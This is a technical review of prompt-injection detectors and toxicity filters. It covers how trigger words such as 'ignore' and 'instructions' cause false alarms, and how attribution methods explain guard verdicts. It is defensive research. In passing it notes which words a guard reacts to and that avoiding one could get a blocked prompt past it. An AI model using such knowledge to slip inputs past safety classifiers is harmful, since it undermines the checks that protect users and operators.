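| InjecGuard | 85.74 | 87.32 | 91.15 | 89.38 | 81.42 |

Prompt Guard 1 accepted three of the 339 sentences. Protect AI scored 56.64 per cent, which Li and Liu describe as close to random guessing. That comparison isn't very informative, because every sentence in the set is harmless, so a guard that accepted everything would score 100 per cent. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta built on a text-generating model, scored 99.71 per cent but detected only 28.28 per cent of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests.

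A detector doesn't have to recognize intent to score well, either. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector built on hand-written text patterns that flagged only 3 of the 339 sentences, an accuracy of 99.1 per cent. With one more detector added, it flagged 13. Such a system can score well simply because its patterns don't match these sentences.

Scores on ordinary text help distinguish guards that react to trigger words from guards that flag most things. Deepset and Fmops rejected about two thirds of ordinary harmless text, and their scores on NotInject hardly vary with the number of triggers. Protect AI v2 accepted most ordinary text, but its accuracy on NotInject fell from 76 per cent with one trigger to 48 per cent with two. That pattern fits a guard that relies on trigger words, although the change in topics could explain some of the fall. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan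 and colleagues, 2026) reports that three families of guards built on text-generating models also flagged more of NotInject as the number of triggers increased.

Prompt Guard 1's result is harder to interpret because the model has three classes. If Li and Liu counted both "injection" and "jailbreak" as rejections, some of its errors would come from the broad injection class that Meta later dropped.

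InjecGuard's score on NotInject probably overstates how well it handles harmless text. Li and Liu retrained it on extra harmless sentences built around words that an earlier version had wrongly flagged. They chose these words differently from those in NotInject, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the sentences from the same instructions, again with one, two or three of the words in each. InjecGuard had therefore been trained on many sentences in the style of the test, and the other guards presumably had not.

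### Taking the trigger words out

A guard might reject a NotInject sentence because of its trigger words, its topic or its style. Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes in their 2026 study of surface heuristics. They tested five guards on the 113 NotInject sentences with three trigger words and on a baseline of ordinary harmless prompts. They then removed the trigger words from the NotInject sentences and tested them again.

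The baseline comparison is the weaker of these tests, because the baseline prompts and the trigger sentences come from different sources. The baseline combines PINT and WildGuard, and guards reject harmless texts from these two sets at very different rates. In Li and Liu's results, Protect AI v2 rejected 2.8 per cent of the harmless texts in PINT and 24.8 per cent of those in WildGuard. Its rejection rate on the trigger sentences was 53.9 per cent, which is 51 points above its rate on PINT and 29 points above its rate on WildGuard. Li and colleagues report a gap of 40 points, which depends on how they weighted the two sets.

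Removing the triggers is a better test because the rest of each sentence stays the same. The table gives rejection rates as percentages. The last column gives the net fall in rejections as a share of the guard's original rejections.

| Guard | Ordinary text | Three triggers | Triggers removed | Share of rejections cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 | 56 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 85 |
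| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 | 18 |
| Fmops | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 | 9 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 1 |

The trigger words caused most of the rejections by Protect AI v2 and Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 rejected about 13 sentences with the trigger words and two without them. Deepset rejected 99 with them and 98 without, so the words don't explain its errors. One possible cause is the narrow range of legitimate examples in its training data.

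Trigger words may still affect Deepset's detector despite this result. Removing them may have lowered its logits without changing its verdicts, and Li and colleagues report only the verdicts.

Deleting words can break a sentence's grammar, but this doesn't seem to have caused many errors in Prompt Guard 2, which rejected fewer of the edited sentences than of ordinary prompts. Protect AI v2 still rejected 23.8 per cent of the edited sentences, compared with 13.8 per cent of ordinary text. The remaining errors could come from the broken grammar, the technical topics or other words that Li and Liu didn't list. Because the test removes all three triggers at once, it can't show whether one of them was responsible or a combination.

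The test also used only 113 sentences, so Prompt Guard 2's rate of 11.5 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 19 per cent. The rate is 4 points above the baseline, a difference well within that uncertainty. The fall after removing the triggers is more convincing, because the same sentences were tested with and without them.

Li and colleagues' published figures for guards don't support their precise claim that a single trigger word raises refusal rates by 40 to 50 per cent while matched control words do not. The sentences contain three triggers, the increase is measured against a different source of text, and the tables have no column for control words. The removal test supports the narrower conclusion that the listed words cause a large share of the false alarms in two of the five guards.

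The same study also found a position effect, but in text-generating models rather than encoder guards. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in a single prompt and gave it to Llama 3 and Mistral models that developers had fine-tuned with StruQ or SecAlign, two methods for resisting injection. The Llama model with StruQ failed to answer 6 per cent of the questions in first position and 90 per cent of those in second position. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 0.5 and 4 per cent.

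Part of this may be the defence working as its designers intended. StruQ trains models to prioritise instructions in the main field over text in data fields, and the Llama prompts put the second question in a data field. That can't explain the results for Mistral, whose prompts put both questions in the same field. There the SecAlign version failed to answer 1.1 per cent of first questions and 89.6 per cent of second ones. An encoder guard could also treat the end of a text as more suspicious than the beginning, but showing this would require placing the same harmless passage at different points in the guard's input.

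### Conflicting figures for Lakera Guard

Li and Liu report that Lakera Guard accepted 87.61 per cent of all 339 NotInject sentences, while Li and colleagues later reported that it rejected 58.5 per cent (about 66) of those with three trigger words. Most of the disagreement remains when only the three-trigger sentences are compared, because Li and Liu's figure for these implies a rejection rate of 20.4 per cent (23 sentences).

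Lakera may have changed its product between the two tests. It runs the guard as a hosted service, so customers can't keep an old version as they could with a downloaded model. But both papers report the same rejection rate on ordinary text, 9.1 per cent. An update that almost tripled the rejections on trigger sentences would probably have affected ordinary text too.

However, Li and colleagues may have taken the baseline figures from the earlier paper. Their baseline rates for Protect AI v2, Fmops and Deepset also match Li and Liu's, apart from rounding. The matching figures give the PINT and WildGuard results equal weight, although PINT supplies about three times as many prompts. Pooling all the prompts would give Protect AI v2 a rate of about 8 per cent instead of 13.8. If the baseline is older than the trigger results, the 49-point gap reported for Lakera Guard is between one version's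 rate on ordinary text and another version's rate on trigger sentences.

The settings could differ as well. A hosted guard may offer stricter and looser thresholds, or return flags for several kinds of problem. Counting any flag as a rejection would give a higher rejection rate than counting only prompt-attack flags.

There are also signs that the two groups ran their tests differently. Deepset's rejection rate on the three-trigger sentences was 96.5 per cent in the first paper and 87.6 per cent in the second, and Fmops's was 93.8 and 86.7 per cent, although both are open models that shouldn't have changed. Protect AI's rate is the same in both papers. Lakera Guard's rate of 58.5 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number of sentences out of 113, since 66 would be 58.4 per cent and 67 would be 59.3 per cent. The other four guards' rates do, if rounded down. Lakera Guard may have failed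 to return verdicts on a few sentences, or the figure may contain a small error.

The removal test matters more here than which of the two figures is correct. Even if Lakera Guard did reject 58.5 per cent of the sentences, it still rejected 47.7 per cent with the trigger words removed, so something other than those words would have to explain most of the rejections. A useful retest would record the date, the settings and the raw response for each sentence.

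### Identity terms, dialect and quoted abuse

Researchers found similar problems in toxicity filters several years before injection detectors existed. In the best-known early study, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon and colleagues trained a convolutional network, an older design than today's encoders, on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments, and the network gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

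To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues wrote short sentence templates and filled them with 51 identity terms, including words for religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations. This produced about 77,000 texts, half of them toxic. Because every term appears in the same templates, a difference in error rates between two terms must come from the terms themselves. They summed the differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate:

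$$\mathrm{FPED} = \sum_t \left| \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t \right|.$$

The sum would be zero for a filter that treated every identity term alike. It fell by more than a quarter when Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples containing the affected terms to the training data.

Templates isolate the effect of a word better than NotInject does, because only that word changes between sentences. In NotInject, each sentence is written around its own trigger words, so the context changes along with them. However, template sentences are short and artificial, and a filter may behave differently on a long comment in which the identity term is one of a hundred words.

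Some cues, such as dialect, can't be reduced to a list of words. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) used an existing statistical model to estimate the dialect of tweets and trained classifiers on public collections of labelled tweets. On one collection, the classifier wrongly labelled about 46 per cent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 per cent of those in white-aligned English.

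Sap and colleagues also found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect, so the labels themselves are part of the problem. If annotators wrongly label a tweet offensive and the classifier flags it, the flag counts as a correct detection, and the measured rate of false alarms could be too low. Anyone testing a filter on harmless text has to decide who judges what is harmless, which is often more contentious for toxicity than for prompt injection.

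HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, tests whether a filter responds to how a sentence uses an offensive phrase. It contains 3,728 short texts in 29 categories. Eighteen categories contain hateful texts, and eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hate, such as a neutral statement about a minority, a negated insult, or a reply that quotes abuse to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers they had fine-tuned on different datasets and two commercial services, Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

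| Filter | Hateful texts correct (%) | Harmless texts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first dataset | 75.5 | 36.0 |
| BERT, second dataset | 65.5 | 48.5 |
| Perspective | 89.5 | 48.2 |
| SiftNinja | 9.0 | 86.6 |

Both BERT classifiers and Perspective misclassified most of the texts that quoted and condemned abuse. SiftNinja did much better on harmless texts, but mainly because it flagged so little, and its accuracy over hateful and harmless texts together was 33.2 per cent. These filters could recognise an offensive phrase but often failed to account for surrounding words that changed its meaning. Two-way attention allows an encoder to use those words, but fine-tuning may not teach it to do so.

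These figures describe classifiers from 2018 to 2021 and shouldn't be read as error rates for current filters. Developers have responded to the findings. For example, Jigsaw's 2019 competition, which supplied training data for the RoBERTa version of Detoxify, scored entries partly on their errors in comments that mention identity groups.

In 2026, Lek and colleagues tested larger guards built on text-generating models. These guards screen for harmful requests in general, so the results don't carry over directly to encoder toxicity filters. The test, PHTest, consists of harmless prompts that seem alarming at first glance, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard, which has about 7 billion parameters, accepted 77 per cent of the prompts, and the largest version of Qwen3Guard accepted 80 per cent. A 2-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian accepted only 28 per cent.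 Llama Guard 3 and 4 both accepted more than 93 per cent, but were worse overall at separating harmful from harmless text on the other benchmarks. Larger and newer models thus still reject some harmless prompts, at widely different rates.

### Cues outside the word lists

A guard can score well on a list of trigger words and still depend on cues missing from the list. To look for these cues, researchers can choose harmless texts by topic instead of vocabulary. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and the behaviour of language models. They took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks without containing any. In a blind check of 200 prompts, two annotators disagreed only once about whether a prompt was harmless.

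Protect AI's guard flagged 21.6 per cent of these prompts and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15.2 per cent. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, by contrast, Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6 per cent of the harmless outputs that software tools returned to an AI agent. Its false-alarm rate seems to depend heavily on whether a text discusses attacks, so it may raise many false alarms on a forum for security researchers but almost none on calendar entries.

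Shire and Kim also trained three classifiers, including one based on DeBERTa-v3-base. In one training run, the DeBERTa classifier gave 32.1 per cent of the harmless security prompts an injection probability of at least 0.9, and gave most of the rest 0.1 or less. A modest change in the threshold would therefore correct few of the errors.

They also ran the classifiers on harmless texts from four specialised fields, with 250 from each. A DistilBERT classifier flagged 0.2 per cent of the medical texts but 25 per cent of the legal ones, which came from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Nobody knows which feature of legal writing caused this, and a list of attack words would probably miss it. The rate for legal texts also varied widely between five training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Two classifiers with the same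 architecture and training data can apparently rely on different cues, so a finding about one set of weights may not apply to a retrained copy.

Formatting is another cue. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Protect AI v2 flagged 0.5 per cent of ordinary web pages and 1.2 per cent of emails, but 30.1 per cent of harmless tool outputs in one benchmark and 66.9 per cent in another. Many tool outputs are records of field names and values that contain no instructions. PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard) flagged 29.5 per cent of the tool outputs in the first benchmark, despite its good result on NotInject, and gave a score of 1.00 to a short record confirming that a password had been updated.

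Formatting contributes to these errors. Removing the field names from a set of tool outputs, leaving only the values, lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent and hardly changed its detection of attacks. Stripping links, badges and tables from software documentation lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate from 24.6 to 5.6 per cent and Protect AI v2's from 9.8 to 4.2 per cent. These tests follow the same logic as deleting trigger words, but they remove several features at once, so they can't show whether PIGuard reacts to the brackets, the field names or the absence of normal sentences.

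Cues can also work in combination. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports tests of StruQ and SecAlign on 61 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" and "override". Models with StruQ refused about 70 per cent of the texts whatever the context. Models with SecAlign refused 45 to 65 per cent of the texts about security, but 3 to 7 per cent of the others. These models generate text, but an encoder guard could learn the same kind of combination. If it did, a test that placed trigger words only in everyday sentences would miss most of the effect.

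Someone has to suspect an unlisted cue before behavioural tests can find it. Testing each word individually is feasible for a small guard, but there are far too many combinations of words, topics and formats to cover. Attributions can suggest candidates, and so can training data when it is public.

Error rates are also weak evidence of how a guard classifies text. Shire and Kim included a filter that flags any text matching a fixed set of keywords and phrases. It flagged 22.9 per cent of their harmless security prompts, almost the same share as Protect AI's 184-million-parameter network. Another of their classifiers, which uses only counts of words and pairs of adjacent words, flagged 40.9 per cent, while their DeBERTa classifier, trained on the same data, averaged 38.3 per cent. The encoders may have learned something close to a keyword list, or they may use more of the sentence and make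 a similar number of mistakes for other reasons. Shire and Kim favour the explanation that their fine-tuned detectors rely on surface features, but only as a hypothesis, because they did not examine the networks' internals or compute attributions.

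## Word-importance explanations of guard verdicts

An attribution method scores how much each token contributed to a single verdict, so it can point to cues that nobody suspected beforehand. For "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", a high score on "ignore" would suggest a cue worth testing on other sentences. But the common methods define a token's contribution differently, so two of them can give different scores for the same verdict even when both work as designed.

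### Methods that score altered copies of the text

The simplest method is deletion, also called occlusion. The auditor removes token $i$, scores what is left and takes the difference:

$$a_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Some researchers replace the token instead of removing it. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) uses a neutral token. Another common choice is the mask token used to pretrain encoders such as BERT, but Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, object that fine-tuning shifts the classifier away from the masked text it was pretrained on. This objection probably applies more strongly to guards built on DeBERTa-v3, which was pretrained on text with replaced words rather than masks.

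LIME removes words at random to make many copies of the text, then fits a linear model to the guard's scores. Let $z_i$ be 1 if a copy keeps word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. LIME chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(s(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2,$$

where $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution for word $i$. Because the copies are random, a second run can give different numbers.

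Shapley values come from game theory. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the score changes when word $i$ arrives. The average change is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[s(S \cup \{i\}) - s(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $S$ is the set already present. The values add up to the guard's score for the full text minus its score for the empty one. Calculating them exactly requires running the guard on every subset of the words, so most people use SHAP, a software library that estimates the values from fewer runs.

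### Methods that use gradients

A gradient measures how the score $s$ would respond to a very small change in a token's starting vector $e_i$. Its length, $\lVert \partial s/\partial e_i \rVert$, is one measure of importance, but it can't show whether the token pushed the score up or down. Gradient times input, $e_i \cdot \partial s/\partial e_i$, has a sign that indicates this direction.

Both describe the guard's behaviour only in the immediate neighbourhood of the text. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline text $e'$ to the real one:

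$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(e' + t(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\,dt.$$

These values add up to $s(e) - s(e')$. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) builds the baseline by keeping the CLS and SEP markers and replacing everything else with mask or padding tokens. The points between the baseline and the input don't correspond to any words, so a variant called discretized integrated gradients follows a different path intended to better represent real text.

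The table compares the computation needed for the programmer's sentence, which has ten ordinary tokens, and for a full segment of 510. The settings for LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients come from *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025).

| Method | Runs, 10 tokens | Runs, 510 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 11 | 511 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 1,000 |
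| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 500 | 500 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | about $3 \times 10^{153}$ |
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 100 forward and 100 backward | 100 forward and 100 backward |

For a short sentence, an auditor can calculate exact Shapley values with about as much computation as a LIME explanation takes. On a full segment, LIME with 1,000 copies estimates 510 weights from fewer than two copies per weight, so its estimates will be noisy.

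Gradient methods need access to the guard's weights, but the other methods also work on a hosted guard that returns a score. If the service returns only a flag, deleting words one at a time still shows which ones reverse the verdict on their own, but not how much the others affect the score.

### When two words act together

Suppose a guard's logit is 3 when a text contains both "ignore" and "instructions", and −3 otherwise. The guard flags a text with both words. Deleting either word lowers the logit by 6, so each word gets an attribution of 6. The two attributions add up to 12, although the words together raised the logit by only 6.

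A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Ignore" contributes nothing when it is added first, because "instructions" is still missing, and 6 when it is added second. Its Shapley value is therefore 3, and so is that of "instructions".

Now suppose that either word alone is enough to add the 6. Deleting one leaves the logit at 3, so deletion gives both words an attribution of zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever word is added first raises the logit by 6 and the other adds nothing, so each again gets 3.

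Each of the other methods belongs to one of these two groups. For the gradient methods, let $u$ and $v$ run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present), and write the first rule as $-3 + 6uv$ and the second as $-3 + 6(u + v - uv)$. For LIME, suppose each copy keeps each word with probability $p$ and all copies count equally. The weight on each word is then $6p$ under the first rule and $6(1-p)$ under the second.

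| Attribution for each word | Both words needed | Either word enough |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 6 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |
| LIME, keeping half the words | 3 | 3 |
| LIME, keeping 90 per cent | 5.4 | 0.6 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients divide credit sensibly between two trigger words, but they give identical answers for a guard that flags a prompt only when both words appear and a guard that flags it when either does. Avoiding one of the words, such as "ignore", would help a programmer get a blocked question past only the first guard. Deleting one word at a time distinguishes the two guards, but it can miss both words when either is enough to trigger the filter.

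Scoring the text with both words, with each word alone and with neither resolves the ambiguity. The interaction

$$s(\text{both}) - s(\text{ignore}) - s(\text{instructions}) + s(\text{neither})$$

is 6 when the guard needs both words and −6 when either is enough. Ten tokens make 45 pairs, which is easy to check. A full segment has 129,795, so the auditor would have to pick the likely ones.

### Choosing the output and the baseline

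These numbers also depend on whether the auditor explains the logit or the probability. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$. At a logit of 8, the probability of injection is 0.9997 and the multiplier is about 0.0003, so the probability barely responds to changes in the logit. This effect is called saturation. At a logit of 0, the multiplier is 0.25, so the same sensitivity in the logit would look about 750 times stronger in this uncertain verdict than in the confident one.

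Saturation scales every token's gradient within a text by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the tokens rank by gradient. It doesn't change their ranking by deletion either, because the probability always rises with the logit. It can change their ranking by LIME, Shapley values or integrated gradients, because these methods average over many versions of the text, some saturated and some not.

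Saturation can also make independent words look redundant. Suppose "ignore" and "instructions" each add 6 to a starting logit of −3, whatever other words are present, so the logit with both is 9. Deleting either word lowers the logit by 6 but the probability only from 0.9999 to 0.953, so each word looks almost unnecessary on the probability scale.

For a guard with two classes, the difference between the logits is usually the best quantity to explain. A single logit can mislead, because a word that raises both logits by 2 has no effect on the verdict. Lee and colleagues describe contrastive versions of the gradient methods, which explain one output relative to another. For a guard with three classes, such as Prompt Guard 1, the auditor should explain the quantity the application compares with its threshold.

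The baseline matters for a similar reason. Shapley values and integrated gradients only explain the difference between the text's score and the baseline's. The deepset guard rejects most harmless text, with or without trigger words, and it might well flag a row of mask tokens. The attributions would then explain why the text scored higher or lower than another flagged input, but not why both were flagged. Reporting the baseline's score beside the attributions would reveal this problem.

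### Comparing explanations with human highlights

Toxicity researchers usually check whether an explanation is plausible by comparing it with words that people highlighted. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab and had three people label each one as hateful, offensive or normal. For posts that the majority called hateful or offensive, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, while the average post had 23.

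Mathew and colleagues then took the five tokens that each explanation ranked highest. They measured plausibility by how well these matched the highlights, using the token F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. They measured faithfulness in two ways. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class and $r$ is the set of five tokens,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

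Comprehensiveness should be high because removing the important words should change the verdict, and sufficiency should be low because those words alone should produce nearly the same verdict. The table shows results for BERT and an older recurrent network, each with ordinary training and with extra training that pushed attention towards the highlighted words.

| Classifier and explanation | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
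|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT trained on highlights, attention | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT trained on highlights, LIME | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| Recurrent network, attention | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent network trained on highlights, attention | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |

The recurrent network is the clearest example of explanations becoming more plausible without becoming more faithful. Training on highlights made its attention much more like a person's, but comprehensiveness barely changed and sufficiency got worse. A moderator would find the new explanations more convincing but have no better reason to trust them. In BERT, the same kind of training made the attention explanations worse on all three measures, while LIME's became slightly less plausible and more faithful.

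The plausibility scores are hard to interpret because many posts contain an obvious slur. Three words accounted for much of the highlighting and appeared in 30 per cent of the hateful posts. An explanation that always pointed to slurs would match the annotators fairly well, even if the classifier relied on other words. The comprehensiveness scores also lack a reference point because the results include no comparison with removing five random words.

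HateXplain is also less useful for studying false alarms. Nobody highlighted anything in the normal posts, since there was nothing to justify, so if a filter flags a harmless post, the dataset has no human explanation to compare with the filter's.

People don't fully agree on which words to highlight either. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement of 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A single "correct" set of words therefore partly reflects majority voting.

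Muscato and colleagues also trained several versions of BERT to match the highlights and used attention as the explanation. One version had a token F1 of 0.681 and a comprehensiveness of 0.406. Another was less plausible, with a token F1 of 0.504, but had a higher comprehensiveness of 0.479. The first version did better on sufficiency, at −0.033 against 0.067. One would expect this conflict in posts where either of two slurs is enough for the verdict, because the highlighted slur alone keeps the verdict but removing it changes little. The study used a single random seed, so some of these differences could be noise.

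### Four methods on one misogyny classifier

In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on 4,000 English tweets and an Italian BERT on 5,000 Italian tweets. They compared gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion (SOC), a form of deletion that averages over different wordings of the surrounding text. The English classifier flagged the sentence "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. The first column of numbers shows how the probability changed when they deleted each word, and the other columns show the attributions.

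| Word | Change after deletion | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SHAP | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.001 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| are | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| a | 0.000 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smart | 0.008 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| woman | −0.476 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

SHAP and SOC both identify "woman" as the trigger. The gradient method ranks "smart" almost as high, although deleting that word barely changed the classifier's output. Integrated gradients gives "woman" a negative value, which would mean the word made the sentence look less misogynous. Attanasio and colleagues ran integrated gradients with the software's default settings, so a different baseline might have worked better.

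Two words interact strongly in an Italian example, a text that opens with a two-word vulgar exclamation and goes on to a crude remark about a woman. The classifier gave it a probability of only 0.03 of being misogynous. Deleting the first word of the exclamation raised this by 0.95, and deleting the second raised it by 0.80. These effects can't be additive, because a probability can't rise by 1.75. But SHAP gave the first word a score of −0.69 and the second only −0.01.

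One likely reason is that the second word is also an insult to women. The word would raise the score on its own but lowers it as part of the exclamation, so the two effects could cancel in the average. In the text without the first word, SHAP gave the second a positive value of 0.15. Someone reading the original SHAP explanation would conclude that the second word was irrelevant, although deleting it reversed the verdict.

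Explanations can also highlight plausible words that made little difference. In a tweet that the classifier correctly flagged, SHAP assigned 0.24 to a vulgar verb, but deleting the verb changed the probability by only 0.0002. The attribution is unfaithful by the deletion test. The verb might still have influenced the classifier, because the tweet contained other insults that could have kept the score high without it.

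Attributions were most useful when they led to a wider check. In one wrongly flagged tweet, they pointed to a vulgar insult that the tokenizer had split into two pieces. Attanasio and colleagues then checked every test tweet containing the insult and found a false-positive rate of 0.93, compared with 0.49 for the whole test set. The scores for a word's pieces should be added together, because SHAP assigned most of the insult's importance to the first piece, while deletion assigned nearly all of it to the second.

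Attanasio and colleagues recommend SHAP and SOC and advise against gradients and attention. Their evidence comes from only a handful of sentences, and they test faithfulness by deleting one word at a time, which probably favours SOC. They also judged plausibility themselves. *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English* (Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid, 2026) instead had users evaluate three techniques. One of the measures was simulatability, which is how well a person can predict what the classifier will do.

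### Necessity and sufficiency

Balkır and colleagues argue that a single importance score mixes two separate properties. A word is necessary for a verdict if changing it would reverse the verdict, and sufficient if its presence produces the verdict whatever the other words are. For a word $x_i = a$, a verdict $y$ and the opposite verdict $y'$, they define

$$N = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big),$$

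$$S = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big).$$

Here $c$ is a text similar to the original, $a'$ is some replacement, and the arrow means putting a word into position $i$. These scores distinguish the two guards in the earlier example. For the guard that flags a text only when "ignore" and "instructions" both appear, each word is necessary but not sufficient. For the guard that flags a text when either word appears, each is sufficient, but neither is necessary while the other is present.

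To estimate the scores, Balkır and colleagues masked random sets of words and had a language model fill the gaps. They trained that model only on text labelled neutral, because a model trained on all kinds of text might add hateful words around the name of a group, and the scores would then attribute the added hate to the name. They did not use BERT because it predicts the original word about half the time, which would make predictable words look unimportant. Each token needs about 100 altered copies of the text, though one copy can be used for several tokens. The quality of the copies falls as the number of gaps grows.

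They applied the method to six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets with either "hate" or "abuse" as the label. The test texts were explicitly hateful sentences from HateCheck about women or Muslims. Results from one classifier show why it helps to measure both necessity and sufficiency. In "These women disgust me so much", the word "women" had a necessity of 0.99 and a sufficiency of 0.3. In the same sentence about Muslims, "Muslims" scored 1 on both. Apparently, "Muslims" was enough on its own for the classifier to detect hate, while "women" was not.

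If so, it should also flag harmless sentences about Muslims. For each group, the table compares the average sufficiency and SHAP value of the group's name in the hateful sentences with the share of neutral or positive sentences about the group that the classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Sufficiency: women | Muslims | SHAP: women | Muslims | Harmless flagged: women | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
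| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 0.82 | −0.07 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.96 |

Across the twelve pairs of classifier and group, the false-alarm rate correlates at 0.95 with sufficiency, 0.76 with SHAP and 0.62 with LIME. SHAP values don't reflect the large difference in false alarms between the two "abuse" classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson data. SHAP gives "Muslims" nearly the same value in both, 0.39 and 0.37, but the first flagged 78 per cent of the harmless sentences and the second 22 per cent.

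Twelve pairs is a small sample, and sufficiency has an advantage in this comparison because estimating it means placing the group's name in mostly neutral text and checking for a flag, which is close to measuring false alarms directly. The result is still useful because it uses explanations of hateful sentences to predict errors on harmless ones.

Necessity predicted a different error, the flagging of complaints about objects, such as a dislike of cauliflower. The Founta "abuse" classifier had the lowest necessity for both group names, so it could flag a sentence without them, and it flagged 37 per cent of these complaints. The Vidgen "hate" classifier had the highest necessity and flagged none.

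Li and Liu ran an extreme test of sufficiency while building InjecGuard. They gave an early version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded which ones it labelled as attacks. This finds words that the guard flags without any context, but it can't find pairs like "ignore" and "instructions" in the first example. A single token is also so unlike normal input that the guard may react differently to it in a sentence.

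### Explanations of prompt-injection detectors

Few researchers seem to have applied SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients to prompt-injection detectors. The closest recent work covers related tasks, such as detecting phishing emails, or examines components of the network instead of input words. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) studies an injection classifier built on DeBERTa-v3-base, with 30,000 test examples, but measures the effect of attention heads. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) applies SHAP to a classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe. It sums the SHAP values of each word's tokens and marks the word as unsafe if the total exceeds a threshold. Because the threshold is tuned to match word labels, agreement with those labels mainly measures plausibility.

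The study of medical abstracts runs SHAP, LIME, deletion and gradient times input on DeBERTa-v3, so the architecture doesn't seem to be the obstacle. An auditor could already run the same software on Protect AI's guard or PIGuard. There is still no comparison of the methods on many injection verdicts, including false alarms, that checks which attributions are faithful.

The best-known explanation of an injection detector is a picture of attention weights. Li and Liu show how two guards distribute attention over "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" Protect AI v2, which wrongly flagged the sentence, puts very high weight on "ignore", while InjecGuard, which accepted it, spreads its attention over all the words. In the caption, Li and Liu attribute Protect AI v2's error to the weight on "ignore".

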